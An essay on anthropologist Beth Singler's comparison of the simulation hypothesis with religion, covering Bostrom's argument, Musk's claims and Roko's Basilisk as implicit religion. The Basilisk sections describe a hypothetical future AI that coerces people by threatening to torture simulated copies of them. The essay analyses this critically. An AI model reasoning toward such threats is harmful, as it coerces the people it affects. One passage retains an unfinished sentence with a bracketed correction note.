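# Beth Singler on the simulation hypothesis as secular religious thought

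## The simulation argument, its following in the technology industry, and Singler's approach

Simulation theory is the popular name for the idea that the universe we observe is a computer simulation, run by someone in a world outside it. Philosophers and science fiction writers had long played with similar ideas, but the present form comes from a short 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The idea has since found a following among technology entrepreneurs, above all Elon Musk, and several writers have remarked on how much it sounds like religion.

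Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies how people who think of themselves as secular talk about artificial intelligence, and how often religious stories turn up in that talk. Her comments on simulation theory are brief and come mainly from a 2022 interview. She has written much more about Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes simulated copies of people who knew of it but did not help to create it. Her comparison of simulation theory to religion is easier to judge if the reader knows the original argument, because Bostrom's 2003 claim is rather different from what Musk tells podcast hosts.

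### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of development survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have most of the technologies that known physics permits.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of people like their own forebears, detailed enough for those people to be conscious.
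3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate independence, the view that consciousness depends on the right computational structure and can occur in silicon as well as in brain tissue. He needs only a weak form of it, in which a computer that replicated the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would produce conscious experience. The rest of his argument depends on this assumption, which he defends only by noting that many philosophers accept it.

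Bostrom next estimates the computing power required. He puts the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The low figure is extrapolated from the computation needed to replicate a well-understood piece of the retina, and the high one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He estimates that the entire mental history of humankind amounts to roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only designs that engineers had already sketched, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could run an ancestor simulation in one second with about a millionth of its capacity, or less. The figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without affecting the argument.

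Simulating the surroundings would take comparatively little computing power, because the simulators could leave out whatever nobody inspects. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars to the few properties we can observe, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks.

The rest is simple probability. Bostrom uses these quantities:

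- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and have the means to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Suppose an average civilisation contains H people before its posthuman stage. Each ancestor simulation then also contains about H people. For every H people outside simulations there are, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I × H people inside them. H cancels, which leaves:

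**f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)**

Pessimistic values for the first two terms still give a high f_sim. If one civilisation in a hundred survives (f_P = 0.01), one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each of those runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000), the product is 100. f_sim is then 100/101, so about 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. With N_I unchanged, f_P multiplied by f_I would have to fall to one in a million to bring that share down to half, and to about one in a hundred million to bring it down to 1%. Bostrom expects N_I to be extremely large, which leaves his three alternatives: f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

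The second alternative is hard to satisfy. Even if posthumans generally thought ancestor simulations were cruel, someone would still have to enforce a ban on them in virtually every advanced civilisation. Without such bans, nearly all posthumans would have to lose interest in running simulations, perhaps because they learn nothing from them and have easier ways to get pleasure.

The derivation also had a flaw. Cancelling H assumes that civilisations which run simulations had early populations about as large as those of civilisations which never do. If the civilisations that never run simulations were astronomically more populous, most people could be unsimulated even with a great many simulations running. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated guide to the debate, lists a 2011 article in which he and a colleague offer two repairs, both of which keep the conclusion.

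The formula concerns observers in general, so Bostrom adds a "bland indifference principle" to get from "most minds like mine are simulated" to "I probably am". If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and I have no information about which group I belong to, then my credence (degree of belief) that I live in one should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect and that a fraction x of the population carries. Without a test, my credence that I carry it should be x, however much I differ from other people in other respects.

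The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts the argument up to this step but rejects the step itself. He examined four readings of the principle and concluded that none supports Bostrom's argument. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle and had not answered the original arguments for it. Oddly, as Bostrom himself points out, Weatherson grants that simulated people far outnumber the rest, which Bostrom does not.

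### The argument and the hypothesis

Bostrom can withhold judgment on that point because the simulation argument differs from the simulation hypothesis. The argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true. The hypothesis that we are living in a simulation corresponds only to the third. A person can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still think the hypothesis false if she accepts one of the other two claims.

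In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would look more precise than his evidence is. He also reports that people often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative is true, but they disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

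The argument implies that nobody can consistently expect our descendants to run vast numbers of ancestor simulations and also feel sure that we live in base reality, the world that is not itself simulated. Evidence can affect how likely each of the three alternatives seems. If humanity came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, the first alternative would look less likely and the other two more likely.

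### The objection from computing cost

Critics often object that no computer could simulate a universe. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza made a detailed argument of this kind in 2025, and *We are probably not Sims* (2020), an article in *Science and Christian Belief*, argues that nobody in our universe could simulate a similar cosmos in fine detail. A universe simulating ours would then have to be very different from it in size and information content, and it is hard to see how we could reason about such a universe at all.

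Bostrom agrees that a complete simulation may well be infeasible, but says his argument does not require one. The simulators have to produce only what the inhabitants notice, as a game engine draws only what the player can see. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds. Bostrom considers two cases to address the problem of reasoning about the outer world. If we live in a simulation, the third alternative is already true. If we do not, our evidence about physics and computing is sound, and the argument can rely on it.

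The reply seems to me-free readers of the 2003 paper a fair one,

 

[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

The reply is fair to the 2003 paper, which already described these shortcuts. But if simulators can fill in any detail and correct any witness, the hypothesis is compatible with whatever physicists might observe, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could design a decisive experiment.

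### Musk's version

Most people know the simulation hypothesis through Elon Musk, who gave his best-known account of it at the 2016 Code Conference in California. Forty years earlier, he said, there was Pong, a video game made of two rectangles and a dot. Now millions of people play together in photorealistic worlds. If games keep improving at any rate, he argued, they will become indistinguishable from reality and run on billions of devices. He concluded that the odds of our living in base reality are one in billions.

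Musk presents Bostrom's first alternative only as a warning. He told the audience to hope that he was right, since otherwise some calamity might stop the progress. He repeated the point on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, where, according to *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*, he predicted that games will match reality "or civilization will end". He omits the second alternative, that advanced civilisations survive but don't bother with ancestor simulations.

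Musk also leaves out the premise about consciousness. A game can look perfectly realistic without containing any conscious beings, because its players are outside it and its characters feel nothing. Such a game does not raise f_sim. Odds of one in billions require f_P × f_I × N_I to be in the billions, and better graphics alone cannot establish that.

Musk's number has since changed. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the chance is 50%. *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that Musk had dined with a physicist who said 0% and a computer scientist who said 100%, and he settled on the middle. The new figure is very different from one in billions, and he did not base it on any count of simulated minds. He added that simulators would cut a boring simulation short, so the most important thing is not to be boring. In 2001 the economist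 Robin Hanson had similarly suggested that people who might be simulated should try to be more entertaining. Bostrom considers Hanson's points possibly sound but weak.

Musk discussed the subject again on 1 December 2026, in an interview for *Tablet* magazine's podcast "God Coded". In the edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he repeats the Pong argument and suggests that the world outside the simulation may be dull, as a film set is compared with the finished film. He also speculates that dark matter could be a bug that appeared when the inhabitants built telescopes good enough to study stars meant as background. Bostrom, by contrast, is very sceptical of reported glitches and expects anyone able to run such a simulation to keep its inhabitants from noticing any.

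### Who promotes the idea now

Musk is by far the most visible promoter of simulation theory. He discussed it with Katie Miller in December 2025 (transcript in Singju Post, 2025), and in October 2026 *Elon Musk’s cryptic matrix post has people questioning reality* (The News International, 2026) covered his remark that "Anomalies in the matrix are inevitable."

Others have studied the idea more closely. Rizwan Virk, an entrepreneur and video game developer, wrote a book called *The Simulation Hypothesis*. The show notes to Our Opinions Are Correct's *no we dont live in a f ing simulation*, a hostile 2025 podcast episode, name him alongside Bostrom and Musk and describe his case as based on the strangeness of physics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, discussed the possibility with Rogan in an episode that Speak's *#2345* transcribes. By October 2026, the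 idea's following in the technology industry was conspicuous enough for Michael Marshall to aim a rebuttal at "the billionaires of Big Tech" in The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation*.

All this amounts to a few prominent people with large audiences. It is poor evidence of what ordinary engineers believe.

Bostrom has a half-serious explanation of why the idea might appeal to someone like Musk. An extraordinarily prominent person may wonder how he came to be that one person among billions. If simulators run many partial simulations centred on the figures who interest them most, with everyone else simulated only roughly and without consciousness, then a large share of conscious observers would be celebrities. The famous would therefore have an extra reason to suspect they are simulated, though Bostrom calls the reasoning behind this "murky".

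### Singler's approach

Singler comes to this material from religious studies. She is Assistant Professor in Digital Religion(s) at Zurich and previously held research posts at Homerton College, Cambridge, and at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. Her first academic book was an ethnography of the "Indigo Children", a New Age idea about specially gifted people. Adherents of the idea mix the vocabulary of evolution and science with that of spirituality. In 2024 she published an introduction to religion and AI and co-edited a Cambridge companion on the same subject. She does her fieldwork online and at events, among people who hold and spread the ideas she writes about.

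She declares herself agnostic about whether such claims are true, as is common in the study of religion, where scholars can describe what a belief does for its holders without judging whether it is true. She therefore does not need to settle the dispute over indifference and the resources needed to simulate a galaxy, or decide whether Musk's 50% is too high. She can examine how people tell the story and what they do because of it. Musk's advice not to be boring would be a good example, though it is not hers, because he draws a rule for living from a claim about probability.

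## Simulation theory as an account of creation

Singler made her main comments on simulation theory in Luke Robert Mason's *God in the Machine w/ Dr. Beth Singler*, an episode of the FUTURES podcast. She was answering a question about another topic and reached her conclusion by way of a Dan Brown novel.

### The 2022 interview

Mason asked about transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He described them as believing that evolution gave us intelligence, which entitles us to direct evolution from now on. He thought this implied that evolution had planned for intelligence to emerge, which sounded to him like intelligent design, the view that a designer guided the development of life. He wondered how people who reason this way could call themselves secular.

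Singler agreed that the matter was fuzzy, "especially if you throw in simulation theory". People can already make computer games that imitate reality to some degree. Someone else may have done this far better during the universe's billions of years, or even before it existed, in which case our entire universe might be a simulation. The same reasoning applies to the simulators' universe and to the one beyond that. She asked where in this series we would reach a "prime universe", her term for base reality.

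She then turned to Brown's *Origin*, which she said contained elements of the same argument. She had read it five times, presumably for *Origin and the End* (2022), her chapter on AI, atheism and the future of religion. One character, whom she described as an Elon Musk or Peter Thiel type, believes he has discovered why life exists. In his theory, life creates order, which allows entropy (roughly, disorder) to increase, and so life helps bring the universe to its end. He shows this to some religious people, and several of them kill themselves. Singler was less impressed by the supposedly devastating discovery, which she read as "just another intelligent design".

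More generally, Singler argued, anyone who supposes there was an intention behind the emergence of our intelligence, and behind the artificial "mind children" that may follow us, has given the universe a telos, or an end it is directed towards. She said that this again "sounds religious".

The listener is therefore partly responsible for applying this conclusion to simulation theory. Singler probably meant the conclusion to cover both cases, since she moved straight from one to the other. But she drew the point about telos from the novel and from transhumanist talk of evolution, and she never suggested that simulators would have a purpose for us.

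Singler does not call simulation theory a "creation myth" in the interview. She comes closest when she jokes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who according to Mason looks younger than he did twenty years ago, is bribing "the creators of the simulation" for a better avatar.

### Prisco's Sysop God

Singler's written work adds a little. The CV on her website (Singler 2026) lists no book, article or chapter with simulation theory in its title, although in 2023 she gave a keynote in Paris called "AI and Religion: Imaginaries, Simulations, and Generated Worlds". Her most useful written discussion is in *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler 2020), which examined 181 tweets containing that phrase. Most were from people who felt that a platform's algorithm had favoured them. One user advised others to give thanks to the simulation every once in a while.

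She compares these tweets with the ideas of Giulio Prisco, a founding member of a transhumanist movement called the Turing Church. Prisco describes two models of God. A "Natural God" emerges from intelligent life in the physical universe and gradually acquires godlike powers. A "Sysop God" (short for systems operator) runs our reality as a computation from a higher level. The second model is simulation theory, and Prisco himself makes and welcomes the comparison with religion.

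To counter Prisco, Singler quotes Mitchell Howe, who wrote that a Sysop would make a strange sort of god because it would want no worship, take orders from mortals, and be unable to claim credit for creating the universe. If Howe is correct, she writes, praise would not move the Sysop behind our simulated universe. But the two men seem to be describing different things. Howe adds that a Sysop may never come into being, which fits a machine that humans might build one day but not the operator of a world we already inhabit. Prisco's Sysop, if there is one, could reasonably claim some credit for creating that world.

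### The argument in four steps

Singler never set her reasoning out formally. A version that covers simulation theory would run roughly like this:

1. Someone made our world.
2. They made it intentionally.
3. Their intention gives our world a purpose.
4. A story about a world made for a purpose has the form of a religious story.

Singler's comparison starts from the simulation hypothesis, so it applies to people who believe that hypothesis, as Musk did in 2016, but not to everyone who accepts Bostrom's argument.

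Even if the simulation hypothesis is true, simulators would explain only the world we see, not base reality. Bostrom considered the possibility of simulations within simulations in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, noting that virtual machines can run inside one another in arbitrarily many layers. If we ever ran ancestor simulations, we would have to suspect that our own simulators were simulated too. He found it unclear whether the series must end. The computing power required makes a long series less likely, because the computers in base reality ultimately have to run every simulated level. In his FAQ, Bostrom expects most simulated civilisations never to run simulations of their own, unless base reality permits infinite computation.

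A theist who is asked who made God can answer that God needs no maker, but a simulation theorist cannot easily say the same about a civilisation that has computers and ancestors of its own.

Step 2 is the safest, given step 1, because nobody runs a detailed simulation of human history by accident. It is also where simulation theory differs from *Origin*. In the novel, as Singler summarises it, life has a function in the universe, but something can have a function without anyone intending it, just as rain wears down mountains although nobody wanted the land to be flat. Brown's character describes a universe with a goal but no designer. Simulation theorists propose designers, usually without a settled view of what those designers were trying to achieve. Intelligent design, in its usual religious use, includes both a designer and a goal. Singler could reply that people who talk about what life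 is "for" tend to assume a planner without noticing. That seems right about how people talk, which is what she studies.

Step 3 is the weakest. An engineer might simulate a million commuters to time a set of traffic lights. The engineer has a purpose, but the commuters would be mistaken to take traffic flow as the meaning of their lives. If our simulators are historians, they may want us only to behave as unsimulated people would have. Bostrom's FAQ discusses Preston Greene's argument about such simulations. If the inhabitants found evidence that they were simulated, their history would diverge from the one the simulators wanted to study, and the simulators might shut the project down. We could serve such a purpose only while we lacked proof of it, whereas most religions with a purposeful creator teach people the purpose so that they can live by it.

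In 2003 Bostrom wrote that if nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral criteria. An afterlife also becomes a real possibility. Even people in base reality would have a reason to behave well, since they could not know they were there, and their reason would strengthen everyone else's. This comes close to a religious ethic, but Bostrom did not make much of it. He thought ordinary empirical study of the world was our best guide to the simulators' intentions, and his FAQ recommends brushing one's teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals.

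Step 3 is stronger in a version of simulation theory that Bostrom does not use. Virk (2025), in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative*, distinguishes an "NPC" version from an "RPG" version. In the NPC (non-player character) version, we exist only in the game's code, like Bostrom's simulated people. In the RPG (role-playing game) version, each of us is a character played by someone outside the simulation who has forgotten the outside world. Players usually have reasons for playing, so the purpose of a life could belong to the person living it. However, Bostrom's calculation gives this version little support, because it counts simulated minds, and here the minds belong to players outside the simulation.

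The choice between the versions may also have social effects. Singler told Mason that some people now call others NPCs, and she tentatively linked this habit to simulation theory. She thought such ideas affect how people treat each other.

### Limited gods

The remaining objection, to step 4, is that simulators would be too ordinary to count as gods. Bostrom himself compared simulators to gods in 2003. They would have created the world we see, could override its physical laws and monitor everything in it, and would be more intelligent than we are. He called these "loose analogies" and imagined that someone might develop them into a "naturalistic theogony". This account of where the gods come from would describe a hierarchy in which each level of simulators answers to the level that simulates it.

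In his FAQ, Bostrom puts more weight on the differences. Simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own universe. They would not be strictly omniscient or omnipotent, and they might be finite. The simulation hypothesis is compatible both with an infinite God who created all of them and with there being no such God. Bostrom also recalls a lifelong atheist who called the simulation argument the best argument for God's existence he had heard and immediately became an agnostic. *‘Simulation theory’ brings an AI twist out of ‘The Matrix’*, a shorter article by Virk in The Conversation, reports a similar reaction from the philosopher David Pearce, who called it the first interesting argument for a Creator in 2000 years. Both reactions seem too quick, because the argument does not establish that we have simulators, and simulators would not have to resemble the God whom the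 atheist had rejected.

Some philosophers have given simulators a place below God within traditional theism. Natural disasters cause suffering that no human chose, which is hard to reconcile with a good and all-powerful God. One old reply is that demons with free will cause the disasters. Bostrom's FAQ cites articles by Barry Dainton and Dustin Crummett on a modern counterpart that replaces the demons with simulators. In this version, the simulators chose to include earthquakes and disease in our world, while the base reality that God created may contain neither.

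The limits of simulators narrow the religious comparison but do not defeat step 4, because a creator need not be all-powerful to count as religious. Singler told Mason that monotheistic traditions rely on the "omnis", her term for omniscience, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. Other traditions have lesser makers and layered worlds. In many Gnostic texts, an ignorant or hostile lower being makes the material world without the approval of the highest God. Neoplatonists describe levels of reality descending from a single source, and some Mormon teaching holds that God was once a man. Virk cites an article by Ian Huyett on the parallels with all three. Bostrom's stack of simulators, each possibly the product of another, resembles these systems much more than it resembles Genesis. The regress that Singler raised as a puzzle is therefore one of the more religious features of the theory.

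### Two writers who welcome the comparison

Singler is mostly interested in people who would dislike hearing that their ideas sound religious. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, draws the connection on purpose. Cannon (2008), in *Generalized Simulation Argument*, observed that the form of Bostrom's argument does not depend on computers. One can replace simulation with terraforming planets and seeding them with life, or with producing new universes. His general version, the Creation Argument, offers two options:

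- **The Creation Hypothesis:** we are almost certainly living in a created world.
- **The Limitation Hypothesis:** we will almost certainly never create many worlds like our own.

At least one must be true, and both may be. Someone who is confident that humanity will create many such worlds must therefore accept that we live in a created one. Cannon adds that he has not proved the Creation Hypothesis and that it does not contradict evolution. He uses the argument as part of the New God Argument, which he first formulated with Joseph West.

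Cannon consulted Bostrom, who agrees that the argument's form can be generalised but says that each application needs its own evidence. For terraforming, one would have to assume that inhabitants could not detect that their planet had been terraformed, that interested civilisations would terraform many planets, and that creatures like us would evolve on them. One would also have to ask whether enough civilisations could have arisen before ours to do this. Cannon's version has similar requirements for every technology it covers.

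The broader hypothesis also involves a weaker sense of "creation". Someone who seeded a planet with microbes billions of years ago may never have thought of us, so this hypothesis gives less support to the steps about intention and purpose than ancestor simulations do.

Virk goes furthest, calling the simulation hypothesis a "religion for atheists" and arguing that it updates metaphors that scriptures have long used. In Genesis, God speaks and the world appears, much as a person can now describe a landscape to an AI system such as Google's Genie 3 and then explore it. Virk thinks this similarity makes the biblical account easier for modern readers to understand. He adds that time inside a simulation need not match time outside it, so the six days of creation could be much longer periods from our point of view.

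The parallel is looser than he suggests. His summary of the creation sequence omits the fourth day, when God makes the sun, moon and stars, having already made the plants. A different clock speed could lengthen the days but would not change their order. A person who prompts Genie 3 also depends on a machine that other people built, and nothing in Genesis corresponds to that machine.

Virk and Singler also explain such parallels differently. Virk suspects that similar metaphors in distant religions may point to a common underlying reality, though he allows readers to prefer a sociological explanation. Singler prefers to explain them by cultural inheritance. "Nothing emerges from nothing when it comes to religious and cultural ideas," she told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, and she applied this even to ideas about creation from nothing. Her explanation needs fewer assumptions.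 Virk says he chose his four themes from many possible ones and that they fit the simulation hypothesis particularly well, so the close fit is weak evidence of a common underlying reality.

### The AI creation meme

Singler has studied the opposite case, in which humans are the creators, much more closely. In Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, God's finger almost touches Adam's. Illustrators of articles about AI often copy the pose with a human hand and a robot hand, sometimes adding a spark between the fingertips. Singler calls these pictures the "AI creation meme". She collected 79 of them, nearly all through an image search, and found them mostly in secular sources such as stock image libraries, business magazines and consultancies' websites. The European Commission used one to illustrate its expert group on AI.

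She told Mason that the image implies a story in which the maker passes something on to its creation, and the creation may turn out to be a faithful descendant or may rebel, as Adam did. She links the possibility of rebellion to popular fears of a robot uprising. Her collection is good evidence that the image is common in secular settings, but it cannot establish that the image makes anyone more afraid of robots, because she analysed the pictures and did not test their effect on viewers.

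In 53 of the 79 pictures the AI's hand is on the left, where Adam's is, and the human takes God's place. In the other 26 the positions are reversed, as if the AI were creating the human. Singler finds that reading tempting but attributes the reversal to design choices, since many of the hands do not follow Michelangelo's poses closely. She adds that she has found the story of an AI creating humans only in "theistic Simulation Theories", and refers to Prisco. This is the closest she comes in these writings to describing simulation theory as a creation story.

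## Roko's Basilisk, simulated punishment and implicit religion

The simulator Singler has written about most is the future AI of Roko's Basilisk, which is a punisher rather than a creator. In 2017 she used the thought experiment, and the uproar it caused among self-described rationalists, as a case study in implicit religion.

### Implicit religion

Edward Bailey, an Anglican priest, developed the concept of implicit religion from the late 1960s. His encyclopedia entry *Implicit Religion* gives several compatible definitions: people's commitments, the "integrating foci" that hold their lives together, and intensive concerns with extensive effects. None of these mentions gods or worship. A football supporter whose friendships, holidays and moods all depend on his club would meet all of them.

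In *The Anglican Sense of "Implicit Religion"*, Jenkins traces the concept to Bailey's parish work. An Anglican priest has a duty of care towards everyone in the parish, including those who never come to church, and Bailey tried to turn that interest in ordinary lives into sociology.

The concept of implicit religion lets a scholar say that someone who rejects religion has commitments that do for her what religion does for other people, but not that she secretly believes in God. Bailey was sympathetic to the popular opinion that everybody has a religion of some sort. If everybody does, finding one among programmers is not a discovery. CRA's *Edward Bailey and Implicit Religion* acknowledges a long-standing complaint that the notion is too vague to be very useful. Nesti (2005), in another encyclopedia entry called *Implicit Religion*, lists several competing terms, including "invisible religion"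 and "quasi-religion", and notes that some scholars want a more precise vocabulary. Singler's use of the concept is therefore most informative where she identifies particular religious arguments or habits.

### Roko's argument

LessWrong is an online forum whose stated aim is "refining the art of human rationality". Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on making advanced AI safe, at an organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want after fuller reflection. On 23 July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument against this proposal. With its background filled in, it runs as follows:

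1. A benevolent AI would want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
2. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who did too little, they may do more.
3. The threat can influence only people who know about it. Roko's targets were potential donors who understood the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
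4. Death need not protect them, because the AI could simulate the dead and punish the simulations.

Step 2 depends on an unusual theory of decisions. Suppose two players must each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets $10, and if neither does, each gets $1. If only one cooperates, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. The standard advice is to defect, since that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of me, we will both make the same choice, so we can only get $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" recommends cooperating here, although neither copy's choice causes the other's. Roko applied the same reasoning to threats. If I could predict the AI's program accurately enough, its policy of punishing people would affect my behaviour before the AI existed.

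Step 4 requires the simulated people to be conscious, as Bostrom's argument does. The AI also needs enough information to reconstruct a particular person, and for most of the dead that information is probably gone. The threatened person must also care what happens to her copy. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of you is you. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, written by critics of LessWrong, concludes that the threat is meaningless to anyone who disagrees with him. That goes too far, since a person could still dread the torture of someone exactly like her, as she might dread the torture of a sister.

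Simulation is less prominent in Roko's own words than in most retellings. In the post's best-known paragraph, the AI creates "a living hell" for the less generous half of those now working to reduce the risks, while people who ignored the problem enjoy a world of plenty. This passage could easily describe people who are still alive when the AI arrives. According to RationalWiki's summary of the rest of the post, the AI simulates people to predict their behaviour and then punishes the simulations.

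Retellings also tend to reverse Roko's conclusion. He wanted researchers to choose a design that could not use such threats; he was not urging anyone to obey. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He suggested that people who already knew too much buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate the winnings. He reasoned that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and make the donation.

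### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and deleted the post and its comments within about four hours. He wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned the topic. The ban lasted more than five years. Roko himself had reported that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

The ban made the post famous. Another member named it in 2011, alluding to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image harms anyone who looks at it. By 2014 *Slate* had called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Because LessWrong members could not discuss it on their own forum, outsiders wrote most of the explanations.

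In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario correct and that shouting at Roko had been foolish. He had feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He argued that the threat fails because an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources on torture. It would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out. Even under his own decision theory, he said, a human would have to know far more about the AI's reasoning than anyone does for the threat to work, and a sensible agent would make it a policy to ignore blackmail.

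His account of his motives is plausible, but he sounded less certain in 2010, when he wrote that the issues discussed were "hopefully" untrue and that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things. By 2014 he was saying that it had not occurred to him for a fraction of a second that Roko might be right.

### Singler's 2017 article

Singler wrote *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* for the 2016 Denton conference, part of an annual series that Bailey founded, and published it in the journal *Implicit Religion*. She examined where Roko's argument came from and how people reacted to it, setting aside whether its logic was sound.

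Singler found that Roko's Basilisk drew on older religious arguments, above all Pascal's wager. Some forum members had noticed this too, and a few said they had already heard about the Basilisk as children in Sunday school. Singler told Sally Adee, the author of an explainer called *Redux*, "This narrative is an example of implicit religion."

Singler also argues that people expect the singularity to be a being with agency, and that this expectation is implicitly religious. Roko, by contrast, used "singularity" for the event and "singleton" for the AI that would rule afterwards. Her point still applies to the singleton, since it makes commitments and hands out punishments. But an AI that pursues goals is an agent by definition, so agency alone is weak evidence of religion. Roko's portrayal of the singleton as a benevolent ruler who judges people by what they knew and what they gave is better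 evidence.

The most distinctive part of the article is about how LessWrong members separate themselves from religion. They want to perfect human rationality, which they contrast with the thinking of "Goddists". Singler is interested in what happens when such a community produces an argument about judgment and hell. The ban and the mockery can show where members think respectable reasoning stops, though neither settles whether the argument works.

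Singler's reference list includes several posts by Yudkowsky, RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, the *Slate* article and some Reddit threads. These are reasonable sources for studying how the idea spread, but less reliable for establishing what LessWrong members thought in July 2010, because outsiders wrote much of the material during the ban. In her later summary of the argument, Singler presents it as a motive for working towards the AI and does not mention that Roko meant it as a reason to change the AI's design.

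### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet even for people who doubt that God exists, because they lose little by believing mistakenly compared with the damnation they face if they mistakenly disbelieve.

We can put the Basilisk in the same form. Suppose that giving everything to AI research would lower my well-being by 100 units, and that the punishment would lower it by 1,000,000. Roko later suggested odds of something like 1 in 500 for the harm. My expected loss from refusing is then 1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000, which is twenty times what I would lose by giving. If the punishment were infinite, any probability above zero would make refusing the worse choice.

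One old reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and some of them may punish the belief he recommends. Suppose a second AI, as probable and as cruel as the first, would punish everyone who helped the first. Refusing still has an expected cost of 2,000, but helping now has an expected cost of 2,100, so I should keep my money. But this reply works only if the two threats are nearly equal. On these figures, helping is worthwhile again if the first AI's probability exceeds the second's by more than 1 in 10,000. Someone who knows of researchers trying to build the first AI, and of nobody trying to build the second, might well think it does.

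A better reply to the Basilisk is that the AI has a reason to make its threat only if people are likely to give in, so a person who reliably ignores blackmail gives it no reason to threaten her. This reply does not work against Pascal, because God's existence does not depend on whether anyone accepts the wager. Pascal also could not use Roko's own solution, because he could not propose a different design for God.

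### The connection with simulation theory

Roko's Basilisk and Bostrom's simulation argument both require conscious simulated people and someone with enormous computing power. They differ in most other respects:

| | Simulation argument | Roko's Basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be simulated | We ourselves, now | Copies of particular people, in the future |
| Why anyone runs the simulation | Any reason will do | To make a threat credible to people in the past |
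| Extra requirement | Simulated people must greatly outnumber the rest | The copy must match one individual closely |
| Conclusion | At least one of three propositions is true | For Roko, do not build this kind of AI |

Someone can accept the simulation hypothesis and reject Roko's Basilisk, or the reverse. The Basilisk could arise in base reality, and we could be living in a simulation whose operators never punish anybody.

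The two ideas connect if the Basilisk has already been built. A person who is not in torment has good evidence that she is not one of the copies now being punished. But if the AI first simulates ordinary lives to see who would have helped, the people in those simulations have experiences like ours, and she might be one of them. Roko did not argue this, though another LessWrong member had posted a similar "you might be the simulation" argument five months earlier. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* raises the possibility that we already live in the AI's simulation and are receiving its rewards or punishments.

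Singler herself links the Basilisk to the simulation hypothesis only briefly. Her 2017 reference list contains nothing by Bostrom. In 2019 she named "artificial simulation" among the ideas Roko had built on, and she remarked while discussing Musk that simulation theory "underlies the idea of eternal punishment" in the Basilisk. This is slightly inaccurate, because the punishment requires that people can be simulated, not that we already are. In her 2022 interview with Mason, she described the transhumanist fear of "a simulated hell" for those who failed to work towards the singularity as the counterpart of the utopia transhumanists hope for. Simulation theory came up separately, later in the interview, when they discussed creation and telos.

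Singler calls the Basilisk implicit religion and connects it to simulation theory, but she does not say in these works that simulation theory is implicit religion too. A reader can extend her analysis that far, but Bostrom's argument lacks much of what made the Basilisk look religious: a judge, a demand for money, and a reason to regret having heard it.

### Hope and despair

Singler returned to the Basilisk in her 2019 article in the journal *Zygon*, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*. She compared people at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university with users of LessWrong. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates had organised the conference for some 50 to 60 people, about four men to every woman. Singler took part in the discussions there and joined the session for newcomers, but on LessWrong she mostly "lurked",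 reading without posting.

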